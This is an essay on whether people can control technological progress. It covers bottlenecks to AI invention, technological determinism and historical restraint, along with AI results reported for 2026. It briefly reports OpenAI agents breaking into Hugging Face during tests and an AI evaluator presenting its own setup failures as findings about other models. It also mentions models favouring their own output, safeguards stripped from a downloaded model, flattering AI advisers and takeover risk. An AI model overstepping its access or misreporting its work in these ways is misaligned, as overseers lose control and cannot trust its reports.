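It is often hard to say which technologies are protective. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield was meant to defend the United States, but critics argued it would make a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union more likely, because the Americans would have less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who wants to release a disease without catching it. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) notes that a technology's danger can depend on what already exists. For example, it matters whether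 an effective missile shield arrives before or after many countries have long-range missiles.

Nielsen therefore wants independent evaluators with varied backgrounds to reassess technologies regularly. AI could do some of this work, and its forecasts would at least make disagreements explicit. But governments would still disagree about whose safety mattered. For example, a missile shield that reassured the US government could alarm the Russian government, even if both accepted the same forecast.

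Somebody also has to pay for protection. Nielsen thinks markets produce safety well when a danger harms customers quickly and obviously. After three Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets do worse when the harm is delayed or falls on people other than the customer. A shop owner has little reason to pay for lamps that mainly prevent an epidemic elsewhere, so governments would probably have to subsidize them.

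### Steering technology for workers

In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2026) apply the idea of steering to jobs by modelling which innovations are best for workers. A company deciding whether to automate a task has little reason to consider the effect on wages elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz consider whether an innovation makes labour more useful, how poor the affected workers are, and labour's share of production costs. Their 2020 draft gives the example of intelligent assistants that make workers more productive. A government could encourage such tools, or tax robots that replace people.

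In their model, steering technology does more good where welfare systems are inefficient. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering first rise and then fall. Once they start to fall, it is better to rely more on redistributing income, and to steer technology towards human well-being instead of productive jobs.

If economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, tools that keep workers useful preserve some of people's bargaining power as well as their wages. But if Korinek and Stiglitz are right, promoting such tools eventually stops being worthwhile, so people would need political rights that do not depend on their jobs. The economists' 2022 slides describe technological progress as driven by human decisions "for now, at least" (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2022).

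### Whether trustworthy AI would arrive in time

The plan works only if people have AI they can trust before the most dangerous technologies arrive. There is reason to doubt they will. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that a leading company could not reliably control systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect most of the risk to come midway through an intelligence explosion. They hope people can use earlier AI systems to coordinate before having to solve the hardest parts of alignment. This seems realistic for tasks whose results people can check, such as drafting a treaty or making short-term forecasts, but less so for judging the long-run effects of a new technology, where human foresight is weakest.

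MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest making useful AI available sooner, for instance by gathering the data it needs to learn particular skills, because even a few months could matter in an intelligence explosion. More controversially, they suggest starting the explosion earlier. If developers found better algorithms now, there would be less room for sudden improvement later, so the change might happen more gradually. But nobody knows exactly when AI progress would become self-sustaining, so starting earlier could bring on the dangerous period before the protections were ready.

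Alignment would not be enough if the AI obeyed anyone who used it. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian quoted in the paper, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. The cult was not very good at using its weapons, but a capable AI could have helped it use them more effectively.

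This makes it harder to share AI widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many people to have superintelligent advice but not instructions for making bioweapons. A company can enforce that distinction if it keeps the model on its own computers. If it lets people download the model, they can cheaply remove the safeguards, as happened with Llama 2. Keeping models on company computers is therefore safer, but it lets a few companies decide who gets advice.

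### Whether asking AI to steer gives up control

Asking AI how to steer technology is a form of delegation. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that AI assistants could negotiate for people and organizations, who would then ratify the agreements. But if the assistants produced hundreds of agreements a week, people would probably approve most without reading them carefully.

People could avoid this by leaving routine matters to AI and spending their own time on the few decisions that would be hard to reverse. They would have to identify those decisions themselves, or at least check the AI's selection, because an AI that made the selection alone would control the agenda. They would also need advice from competing systems, and enough expertise to understand why the systems disagreed.

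The character of the AI matters too. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build advisers that present a range of views and encourage people to question their own. They admit that politicians often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, so some might prefer an AI that flattered them. A good test of an adviser would be whether its users got better at catching its mistakes. If they got worse, they would be losing control even if their decisions improved.

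### Who would control the steering

An institution strong enough to stop any dangerous technology would be worth capturing. Bostrom's 2002 proposal shows how much power such an institution might have. He thought countries should be prepared to use force against any country that refused to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere. He also suggested that the world might eventually need a single agent at the highest level of organization, which he called a singleton. He answered the worry about tyranny by saying that a singleton could be a democratic world government with many independent groups inside it. But a democratic constitution would not necessarily protect such a government from a coup, especially if AI had replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part.

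Buterin would rather spread power out, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say many of the strategies they favour fit his approach. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose distributing data centres and chip production among democratic countries, and training AI to refuse to help with power grabs, even legal ones. These measures would make it harder for a small group to seize power, but they would also weaken collective control over technology, because any country with its own chips could leave an agreement. Broad cooperation would then depend on members detecting cheating early enough to respond.

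AI could make agreements more dependable by enforcing them automatically. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine "treaty bots" that hold both sides to a bargain, perhaps indefinitely, but they warn that such a treaty could last even after both sides regretted it. C. S. Lewis similarly argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that a generation with the power to shape its descendants as it pleased would leave them weaker. Negotiators could let each treaty expire unless later governments renewed it. This would preserve those governments' right to choose, but also give rivals a date on which they could start building whatever the treaty had banned.

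## The case that people will remain essential to invention

Most of the arguments so far assume that AI could take over the work of inventing, but Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford who studies AI and work, thinks that invention would still depend on people. In *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?* (2026), he grants for the sake of argument that future systems will be far better than today's at learning, experimenting and finding solutions. He argues that the last-invention thesis still fails, because having ideas is only one part of invention, AI would have to beat people who use AI, and much of the practical knowledge that invention requires has never been written down.

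If Frey is right, the argument for a loss of control is weak at its third step, the claim that people will contribute less and less to invention.

### The slowest stage sets the pace

Frey compares invention to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold, although its engines and software worked. Similarly, AI might find a promising drug quickly, but the drug helps nobody until someone has tested it on patients, won approval for it and manufactured it in quantity. Frey expects people to move to these later stages as AI takes over the early ones.

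Simple arithmetic shows how much the slow stages matter. Suppose it takes four years to find a drug and test it in the laboratory, and eight more for clinical trials and approval. If AI makes the laboratory stage a hundred times faster, it shrinks from four years to about two weeks, but the drug still takes just over eight years instead of twelve. In general, if one stage takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

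overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. For the drug, *f* is one third, so the whole process becomes about 1.5 times faster, and even instant discovery would hardly improve on that. The table applies the formula to four imaginary projects with round numbers for their durations.

| Project | Research and design | Trials, licensing and construction | Total now | Total if research is 100 times faster | Overall speed-up |
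|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 8.0 years | 1.5 times |
| Battery material | 10 years | 5 years | 15 years | 5.1 years | 2.9 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 times |
| Nuclear reactor | 5 years | 15 years | 20 years | 15.1 years | 1.3 times |

These figures show how long one invention takes, not how many arrive each year. If AI found a hundred times as many good drugs and hospitals could test them all at once, patients would still wait eight years, but they would then get a hundred times as many. Hospitals would run out of volunteers long before they could test that many. But AI could choose better drugs to test. If one drug in ten now survives its trials and AI raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs.

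The disagreement is partly about what "invention" means. Good meant designing machines, whereas Frey includes everything up to the point where a product improves people's lives. If AI designed every new drug and people ran the trials, the last-invention thesis would be true in Good's sense but false in Frey's. The slow stages, such as trials, are therefore evidence that progress would still need human work, but not that it would need human inventors.

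### People with AI against AI alone

By Frey's reasoning, AI would make human inventors unnecessary only if it outperformed inventors who use the same AI. Frey thinks that people and AI have different blind spots, so a team of both would catch mistakes that either would miss alone. His example is the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, yet in 2023 an amateur reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into positions unlike those in their training.

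However, the amateur had learned the trick from another program, which researchers had trained to look for such weaknesses. AI may therefore be able to find other AI systems' blind spots without much human help.

Chess gives Frey's view even less support. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share much of his outlook, but they concede in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They think chess is unusual because so much of it depends on fast calculation. They argue that such speed matters little in most real work, and that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

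Frey's argument holds only if the human partner has different blind spots from the AI and also knows when to overrule it. Someone who overrules a much better player at the wrong moments will make the team worse, even if that player has weaknesses.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Much knowledge is tacit, meaning people have it but cannot easily put it into words. Frey points out that Henry Ford's achievement with the Model T lay less in the car's design than in how he organized its production. Delegations came from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union to see the factories because no blueprint contained what they needed to know. Toyota's rivals later had similar trouble copying its production system. An AI trained on every engineering textbook would still lack this knowledge.

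Companies could try to capture what workers know by filling their factories with cameras and microphones. Frey replies that workers might not share their knowledge under surveillance, and that recording everything would conflict with European privacy law. Privacy law is an obstacle in Europe, but a company could still film its factories in countries with looser rules.

The history of Ford's factories also shows that tacit knowledge can spread from one place to another. The visitors learned by watching, then went home and practised. AI systems with robot bodies might be able to do the same, though there is reason to doubt that current AI learns well from practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI models showed little sign of learning from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, designed the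 test to detect when models start to learn this way.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on where control lies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society about as slowly as electricity did. They distinguish three stages, each slowed by different obstacles: the invention of new AI methods such as language models, the development of useful applications, and the adoption of those applications by people and organizations.

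In invention, researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. For example, they neglected neural networks for decades. In application, progress is often slow because AI has to learn from real use, where mistakes have serious consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because companies could not safely put large numbers of half-trained cars on the road.

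Adoption can be the slowest stage. Electric generators made little difference to productivity statistics for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed their workers. A battery or medical device would face similar delays even if AI invented it in an afternoon.

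Narayanan and Kapoor see these delays as opportunities for control. AI does good or harm mainly when people use it, so companies, regulators and customers have many chances to change or refuse it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they extend this argument to AI that improves itself. Many of the limits on such a system would be external, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, a new drug would still need a licence, however capable the AI became. They acknowledge, though, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

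They prefer to control AI with methods that engineers already use on other machines, such as regular audits, limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They do not want people to approve every action an AI takes, because people would either approve everything without looking or lose out to less careful competitors. They predict that more and more human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

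Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about competition than Vinge or Aguirre. They cite industries from steamboats to meatpacking in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore regulate each industry separately instead of restricting AI development. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that efforts to stop AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint.

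This approach is most convincing for products that need many customers to accept them, such as a diagnostic tool that a hospital can refuse if it is unreliable. It is less convincing for a virus, which someone can release without anyone else's consent. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although military rivalry is one of the main reasons states give for not slowing down. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal tests, so regulating the sale and use of finished products would not have prevented the harm.

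Adoption may also be speeding up. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that its price is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that using AI often is different from reorganizing a factory around it. But *AI is Not Normal Technology* fairly objects to their comparison with electricity, arguing that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and still differ from those of earlier technologies.

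### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs.

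The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams describes it as stronger than the one OpenAI released in September. Linford (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that OpenAI also has an AI-made proof about the Yang–Mills theory of fundamental forces.

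These results make it hard to argue that AI cannot do original intellectual work. But mathematics is close to an ideal case for AI, because a proof needs no clinical trial or factory and a computer can check it. In Amdahl's law, this means *f* is close to 1, so speeding up the research speeds up the whole process by almost as much.

People and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started in an easier area of mathematics, then steered the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. This fits Frey's picture of people and AI working as a team. It is less clear how long people will be needed, since Linford describes OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof as made by AI.

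However, human understanding has not kept up. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof, it ran to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. For a theorem, this is mainly a disappointment, but if engineers knew only that a new reactor design passed every automated check, they would have trouble judging what might go wrong with it.

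Even after a computer checks a proof, people have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. OpenAI appointed physicists to examine the computer-checked version of its Yang–Mills proof, and they affirmed it.

Medicine is a clearer example of how much work remains after the thinking is done. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that a laboratory made 322 proteins that OpenAI had designed with its model GPT-6.2, and that 35 of them attached to their targets. An 11% success rate may be very useful to a laboratory that can test hundreds of proteins at once. But attaching to a target is an early step towards a drug, and years of trials follow.

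### Where AI still falls short of good employees

Epoch AI has tested AI on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those needing judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

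A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious weakness in an AI meant to check other AI.

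The finding about reused ideas supports Frey, who told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that most material progress comes from doing things that were previously inconceivable. If people had only automated existing work since 1800, he said, they would have productive farms and cheap textiles but no aeroplanes, vaccines or computers.

One explanation for why AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis but fail at routine office research is that a proof checker catches mistakes immediately, whereas nobody can automatically score a research plan or the clarity of a chart. Inventions in medicine and energy involve both kinds of work, so an AI might design an excellent molecule but choose the wrong disease to treat with it.

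Epoch's tests are weak evidence about the long run, though. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% in November, 17 points above October's best score, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer and so leaves out most of the slow stages that Frey's argument depends on.

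### Bottlenecks can shrink

The slow stages are slow for different reasons. A trial that measures whether a drug prevents strokes over five years takes five years, and more intelligence will not shorten it. Construction is slow partly because skilled workers are scarce, so capable robots could speed it up. Licensing is slow because people have decided to be careful, a decision they can reverse.

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much governments can speed up testing. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and the United States authorized it that December. Testing took almost all of that time, as Frey could fairly point out, but companies finished it in months rather than the usual years because governments paid for factories in advance and allowed phases of testing to overlap.

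AI would increase the pressure to take such shortcuts. In the example of the twelve-year drug, halving the trials alone from seven years to three and a half would save 29% of the total time at today's pace of research, but 44% once AI had made discovery a hundred times faster. Frey concludes that people are becoming "the world's most decisive bottlenecks". He means this as good news for workers, but companies and governments usually try to get rid of bottlenecks.

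Haste can also do damage. AI now finds software flaws faster than people used to, and software companies have to fix them. Linford (2026) reports in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* that bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress that rushed fixes had caused outages. Accidents like these might persuade governments to keep careful testing, at least where the harm is quick and visible.

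### Necessary but not in charge

Even if Frey is right that invention will continue to depend on people, they could still lose control of it. Ford depended on the know-how of its factory workers, and in 1914 it roughly doubled their basic pay to $5 a day, largely to stop so many of them from quitting, but they gained no say over what the company made. Drug trials are a clearer example, because they cannot run without volunteers, yet the volunteers have no influence over which drugs companies develop.

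Being necessary gives people control only if they can refuse to cooperate and their refusal changes what happens. This is more likely if Frey is right. If factories still need experienced engineers, those engineers can object to a dangerous product together, and a government that needs taxes from such workers has a reason to listen to them. But people's control also depends on their role. A regulator who must approve a reactor can stop it, while a technician who maintains the robots that build it can probably only resign, and the company may find a replacement.

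The people in charge could also delegate their decisions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives handing most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. The company would still need people to run its trials and factories, but they would carry out plans an AI had chosen. This is the reverse of Good's 1962 scenario, in which people gave the orders but did little of the science.

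Frey also argues that people would remain necessary because responsibility cannot be automated, even if thinking can. The law may well keep requiring a named person to answer for a new drug or reactor, and that person would have the formal power to reject it. But to use that power, they would need to understand the AI's proposal well enough to find fault with it, and their job would have to be secure enough that they could delay the project without losing it.

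## The case that technological progress was never under human control

Every argument so far assumes that people have some control over technology to lose, which technological determinists doubt. They hold that physical facts and incentives fix the course of technology and leave little room for choice. If they are right, advanced AI cannot take control of technological progress away from humanity, because humanity never had it.

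### The stream and the valley

The boldest recent version of this case is *The future of AI is already written* (2025) by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They had to decide whether to build AI agents that replace workers or tools that help them, and concluded that this was a false choice. They argue that somebody will build agents because agents are more useful, so a company can only decide whether to go first. They compare humanity to a stream that runs down to the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way.

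Their main evidence is that several people often invent the same thing at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought that such coincidences were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. By their estimate, enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

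Proponents of this view also argue that isolated societies converge on similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, money, tax officials and a standing army.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that few inventions depend on one inventor. If Bell had refused to work on the telephone, Gray would have supplied one. But a single inventor's refusal is the weakest way to control technology, and a law against telephones would have stopped both men. Hall and Héroult worked on opposite sides of an ocean, but they had learned the same chemistry, and both their countries were starting to generate cheap electricity and wanted cheap aluminium. Their simultaneous invention is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a society that did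 not want the product.

To support their claim that societies cannot refuse a technology, Barnett and colleagues also argue that the true test is a technology with no substitute. A country can easily give up nuclear power, they say, because it can burn coal or gas instead. Nothing else can replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. Other restrictions failed too. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed within five years.

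Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but they think it proves little because cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. AI that can do any job would quickly benefit almost every industry. For example, a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms, while a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time.

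### Autonomous technology

Earlier determinists were more worried than the founders of Mechanize. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that "technique", the search for the most efficient method in every area of life, now followed its own logic. In his view, people still made choices, but the demands of the situation put them under so much pressure that technique in effect determined their choices.

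The American political theorist Langdon Winner showed in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) how technological progress could be outside human control even if machines have no will of their own. Adopting one technology commits people to the others it depends on. Cars, for example, need roads, fuel and traffic control. Winner wrote that a technology requires "the entire set of means to the means", a phrase quoted by The Society Pages. People may also change their goals to suit their tools, which Winner called reverse adaptation, according to Mars Hill Audio. For instance, a school that buys software for marking multiple-choice tests may start to value whatever such tests can measure.

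Reverse adaptation makes control hard to judge, because people might get every technology they choose even though earlier technologies had shaped what they wanted. But Winner thought people could influence technology. Large systems are slow to change because so much depends on them, and a society that recognizes this can be more careful about which ones it starts.

### Competition as the driving force

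Later historians and sociologists known as social constructivists thought that writers like Ellul had treated an abstraction as if it could act. When they studied how the bicycle or the aeroplane developed, they found people with rival designs and mistaken expectations, and many dead ends. Nothing about the final shape was certain at the start. By the time the political scientist Allan Dafoe was a doctoral student, his department regarded technological determinism as a straw man.

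Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, thought both sides had a point. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the constructivists' methods suit studying the details of a single invention but not long-term trends. Over centuries, transport has become faster and materials more durable. Some changes persisted even though they made many people worse off. Farming, for example, probably left the typical person less healthy than hunting and gathering had.

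Dafoe's 2015 theory explains these trends by military and economic competition. Most groups could ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, its rivals must do the same or lose resources to that group. Eventually the technology is everywhere, whether or not most people wanted it.

The pressure depends on the size of the advantage, as a simple model shows. Suppose the countries that adopt a technology begin with a share *p* of world output. Their output grows by a factor *a* each year and everyone else's by a factor *b*. The adopters will produce half of world output after

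years = ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / ln(*a* / *b*)

If they start with 1% and grow by 3% a year while the others grow by 1%, this takes about 234 years, so the others have a long time to decide. If AI raised the adopters' growth to 30% a year, it would take about 18 years.

Japan's experience with guns fits Dafoe's theory. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes that the Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. Historians disagree about how strict the ban was, but guns mattered much less in Japan than in Europe. The shoguns had ended the civil wars and kept most foreigners out, so they had no rival who could punish them for falling behind. That changed in 1853, when the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and Japan soon rearmed.

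Dafoe's version of determinism is more convincing than the image of a stream because it limits the loss of control to cases where a technology gives a large advantage, rivals can exploit it, and no agreement or higher authority restrains them. This kind of competition is also the second step in the argument that AI will end human control, so Dafoe's theory makes that argument more plausible. It still allows that people had some control before AI.

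### Drago's reply to Mechanize

Drago's *Technocalvinism* rebuts the Mechanize essay section by section. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved, because Drago thinks Mechanize's founders use inevitability to excuse their own choices. Drago also has a commercial interest, since his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI that serves individual users.

Drago disputes the claim that societies converge, pointing out that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that they could still have made wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The wheel is a good example of a useful technology that a capable society left unused for centuries, but it is weaker evidence that such a society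 can hold out against competitors, because the Spanish brought carts and conquered Mexico.

Drago's best example of steering technology is renewable energy. Barnett and colleagues say people can choose between technologies only when a good substitute exists, and for a long time fossil fuels had none. But governments and investors spent heavily on solar and wind power until it became cheap enough to compete. So people can sometimes create the substitute they need to refuse a technology. Drago hopes to do the same with AI that assists people instead of replacing them. He expects strong demand because workers will pay for tools that keep them employable, but he warns that this market could disappear if workers lose their incomes to automation first.

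He also cites the Apollo programme, which developed technologies long before the market would have. But it is easier to speed up a technology than to stop it. One determined government put people on the Moon, but if one government had refused, another could still have gone.

Drago's most serious charge is that the determinists have made their claim impossible to test. They first say that technologies appear almost as soon as they are possible, then limit this to technologies with overwhelming advantages. If a technology fails to appear, they can say that its advantage was too small or that not enough time has passed. A fair test would need a technology they had already named as decisive, such as nuclear weapons, for which the record is mixed.

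In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy takes a position between the two. He imagines rerunning human history and asks whether the same inventions would appear. He suspects that the major ones would turn up eventually, because people can survey the possibilities and only some of them are useful. But existing technologies can be combined in vastly more ways than anyone can explore, and the combinations that get an early lead tend to attract more investment and improve faster. He concludes that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of inventions.

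### What there would still be to lose

Clancy's view leaves people with a good deal of control, since controlling technological progress includes controlling its timing and terms. Even Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology or regulate its use. They dismiss this as delaying the inevitable, but a delay can affect who gets hurt. Drago points out that Barnett himself has estimated about a one-in-three chance that AI will push wages below subsistence within 20 years. If that happens, it matters a great deal whether governments have first found another way for people to live.

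Humanity's ability to coordinate can also change. In 1800 there was no organization through which the world could have agreed to give up a technology. By 1980 countries had worked together to eradicate smallpox, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they gave up most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. If this ability kept growing, people might one day steer technology on the largest scale, as those who hope for a choice transition imagine. A permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover would end that possibility, so humanity could lose the chance to gain control even if it has never had much.

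### Rival readings of history

Both sides can find support in the past because they interpret it differently. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied a closely related dispute over whether artificial general intelligence will transform society. They found that much of it rests on beliefs about history and technological change that no technical result can settle. The two sides make different assumptions about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether progress will accelerate or slow down.

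The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about whether technological growth is exponential, as Kurzweil believes, or the steep part of an S-curve that will level off, as Modis believes. Early data cannot settle the matter because the two curves are nearly identical at first. When a quantity on an S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, an exponential curve fitted to its early growth is only about 1% too high. At half the ceiling, the exponential curve is 100% too high. Modis has also had trouble predicting ceilings. In 2005 he projected that internet use would level off at around 72%, but it has since passed 90% in the United States.

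A smooth trend can still be under human control. Fisher and Severini cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that research productivity was halving about every 13 years. To keep a trend such as Moore's law going, companies had to hire more and more researchers. The trend would have slowed if the companies had stopped paying them, though from a distance it looks like technology advancing by itself.

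Fisher and Severini report a sceptical argument that AI trained on human work will not surpass it. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, which came after they wrote, count against that argument, but the pair's warning about competition still applies. If artificial general intelligence becomes inevitable, they think it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. A company that expects its rivals to build it has a reason to hurry, and its hurry gives the rivals the same reason. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), wrote more generally that technology may not drive history, but the belief that it does "has real consequences" when influential people hold it.

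The journalist Karen Hao goes further. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, she regards talk of inevitability as a political choice that protects a few companies from accountability. She may be right about whom the belief serves, but it could still be true. The best way to check is to look at what happened when people tried to hold a technology back.

### The record of restraint

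Restraint is more common than most people think. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though he says many need further study. They include the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and weapons for scattering radioactive dust, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas argues that such cases are easy to miss because weapons that nobody built are little known, and people tend to assume later that they would never have worked.

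But a long list of abandoned projects does not prove that people can steer technological progress. Many end because they cost too much or because officials quarrel. Some of the explanations given for why technologies were abandoned are also doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars, but the electric cars' heavy batteries and short range must have mattered as well.

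The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back out of concern for harm to others. The group has investigated three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what each kind of restraint cost:

- Countries that rejected nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
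- Opposition to experiments on cooling the planet artificially could cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- The reluctance to test Covid-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and 100,000 to a million lives.

These cases show that societies sometimes forgo enormous benefits, wisely or not, but they are weaker evidence that anyone resisted a strong temptation. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges that it is unclear who could have captured the gains. A vaccine two months earlier would have been worth trillions to the world, but its maker would have received only a small part of that. AI companies expect to keep a much larger share of the value they create.

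Five better-known cases cover a wider range of temptations.

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974, biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The halt lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and could enforce them because it funded much of the research. The scientists lost little by waiting. By 1978 researchers had used bacteria to make human insulin, and the United States approved it as a medicine in 1982. The institutes relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

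In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Nearly 30 years later, no birth of a cloned person has been confirmed. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning, but the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States never passed a federal ban. The method's low success rate discouraged people from trying, since Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs. Few people wanted a clone, and a doctor who produced one would have faced disgrace.

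**Heritable gene editing.** In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A group of prominent researchers called for a worldwide moratorium in 2019. Governments never agreed to one, but in the seven years after He's announcement nobody else publicly reported an edited baby. By 2025, however, American start-ups were raising money to develop the technique. Restraint was possible again after He's breach because the harm was limited to a few children, but it would have been harder to restore if he had released something that copied itself.

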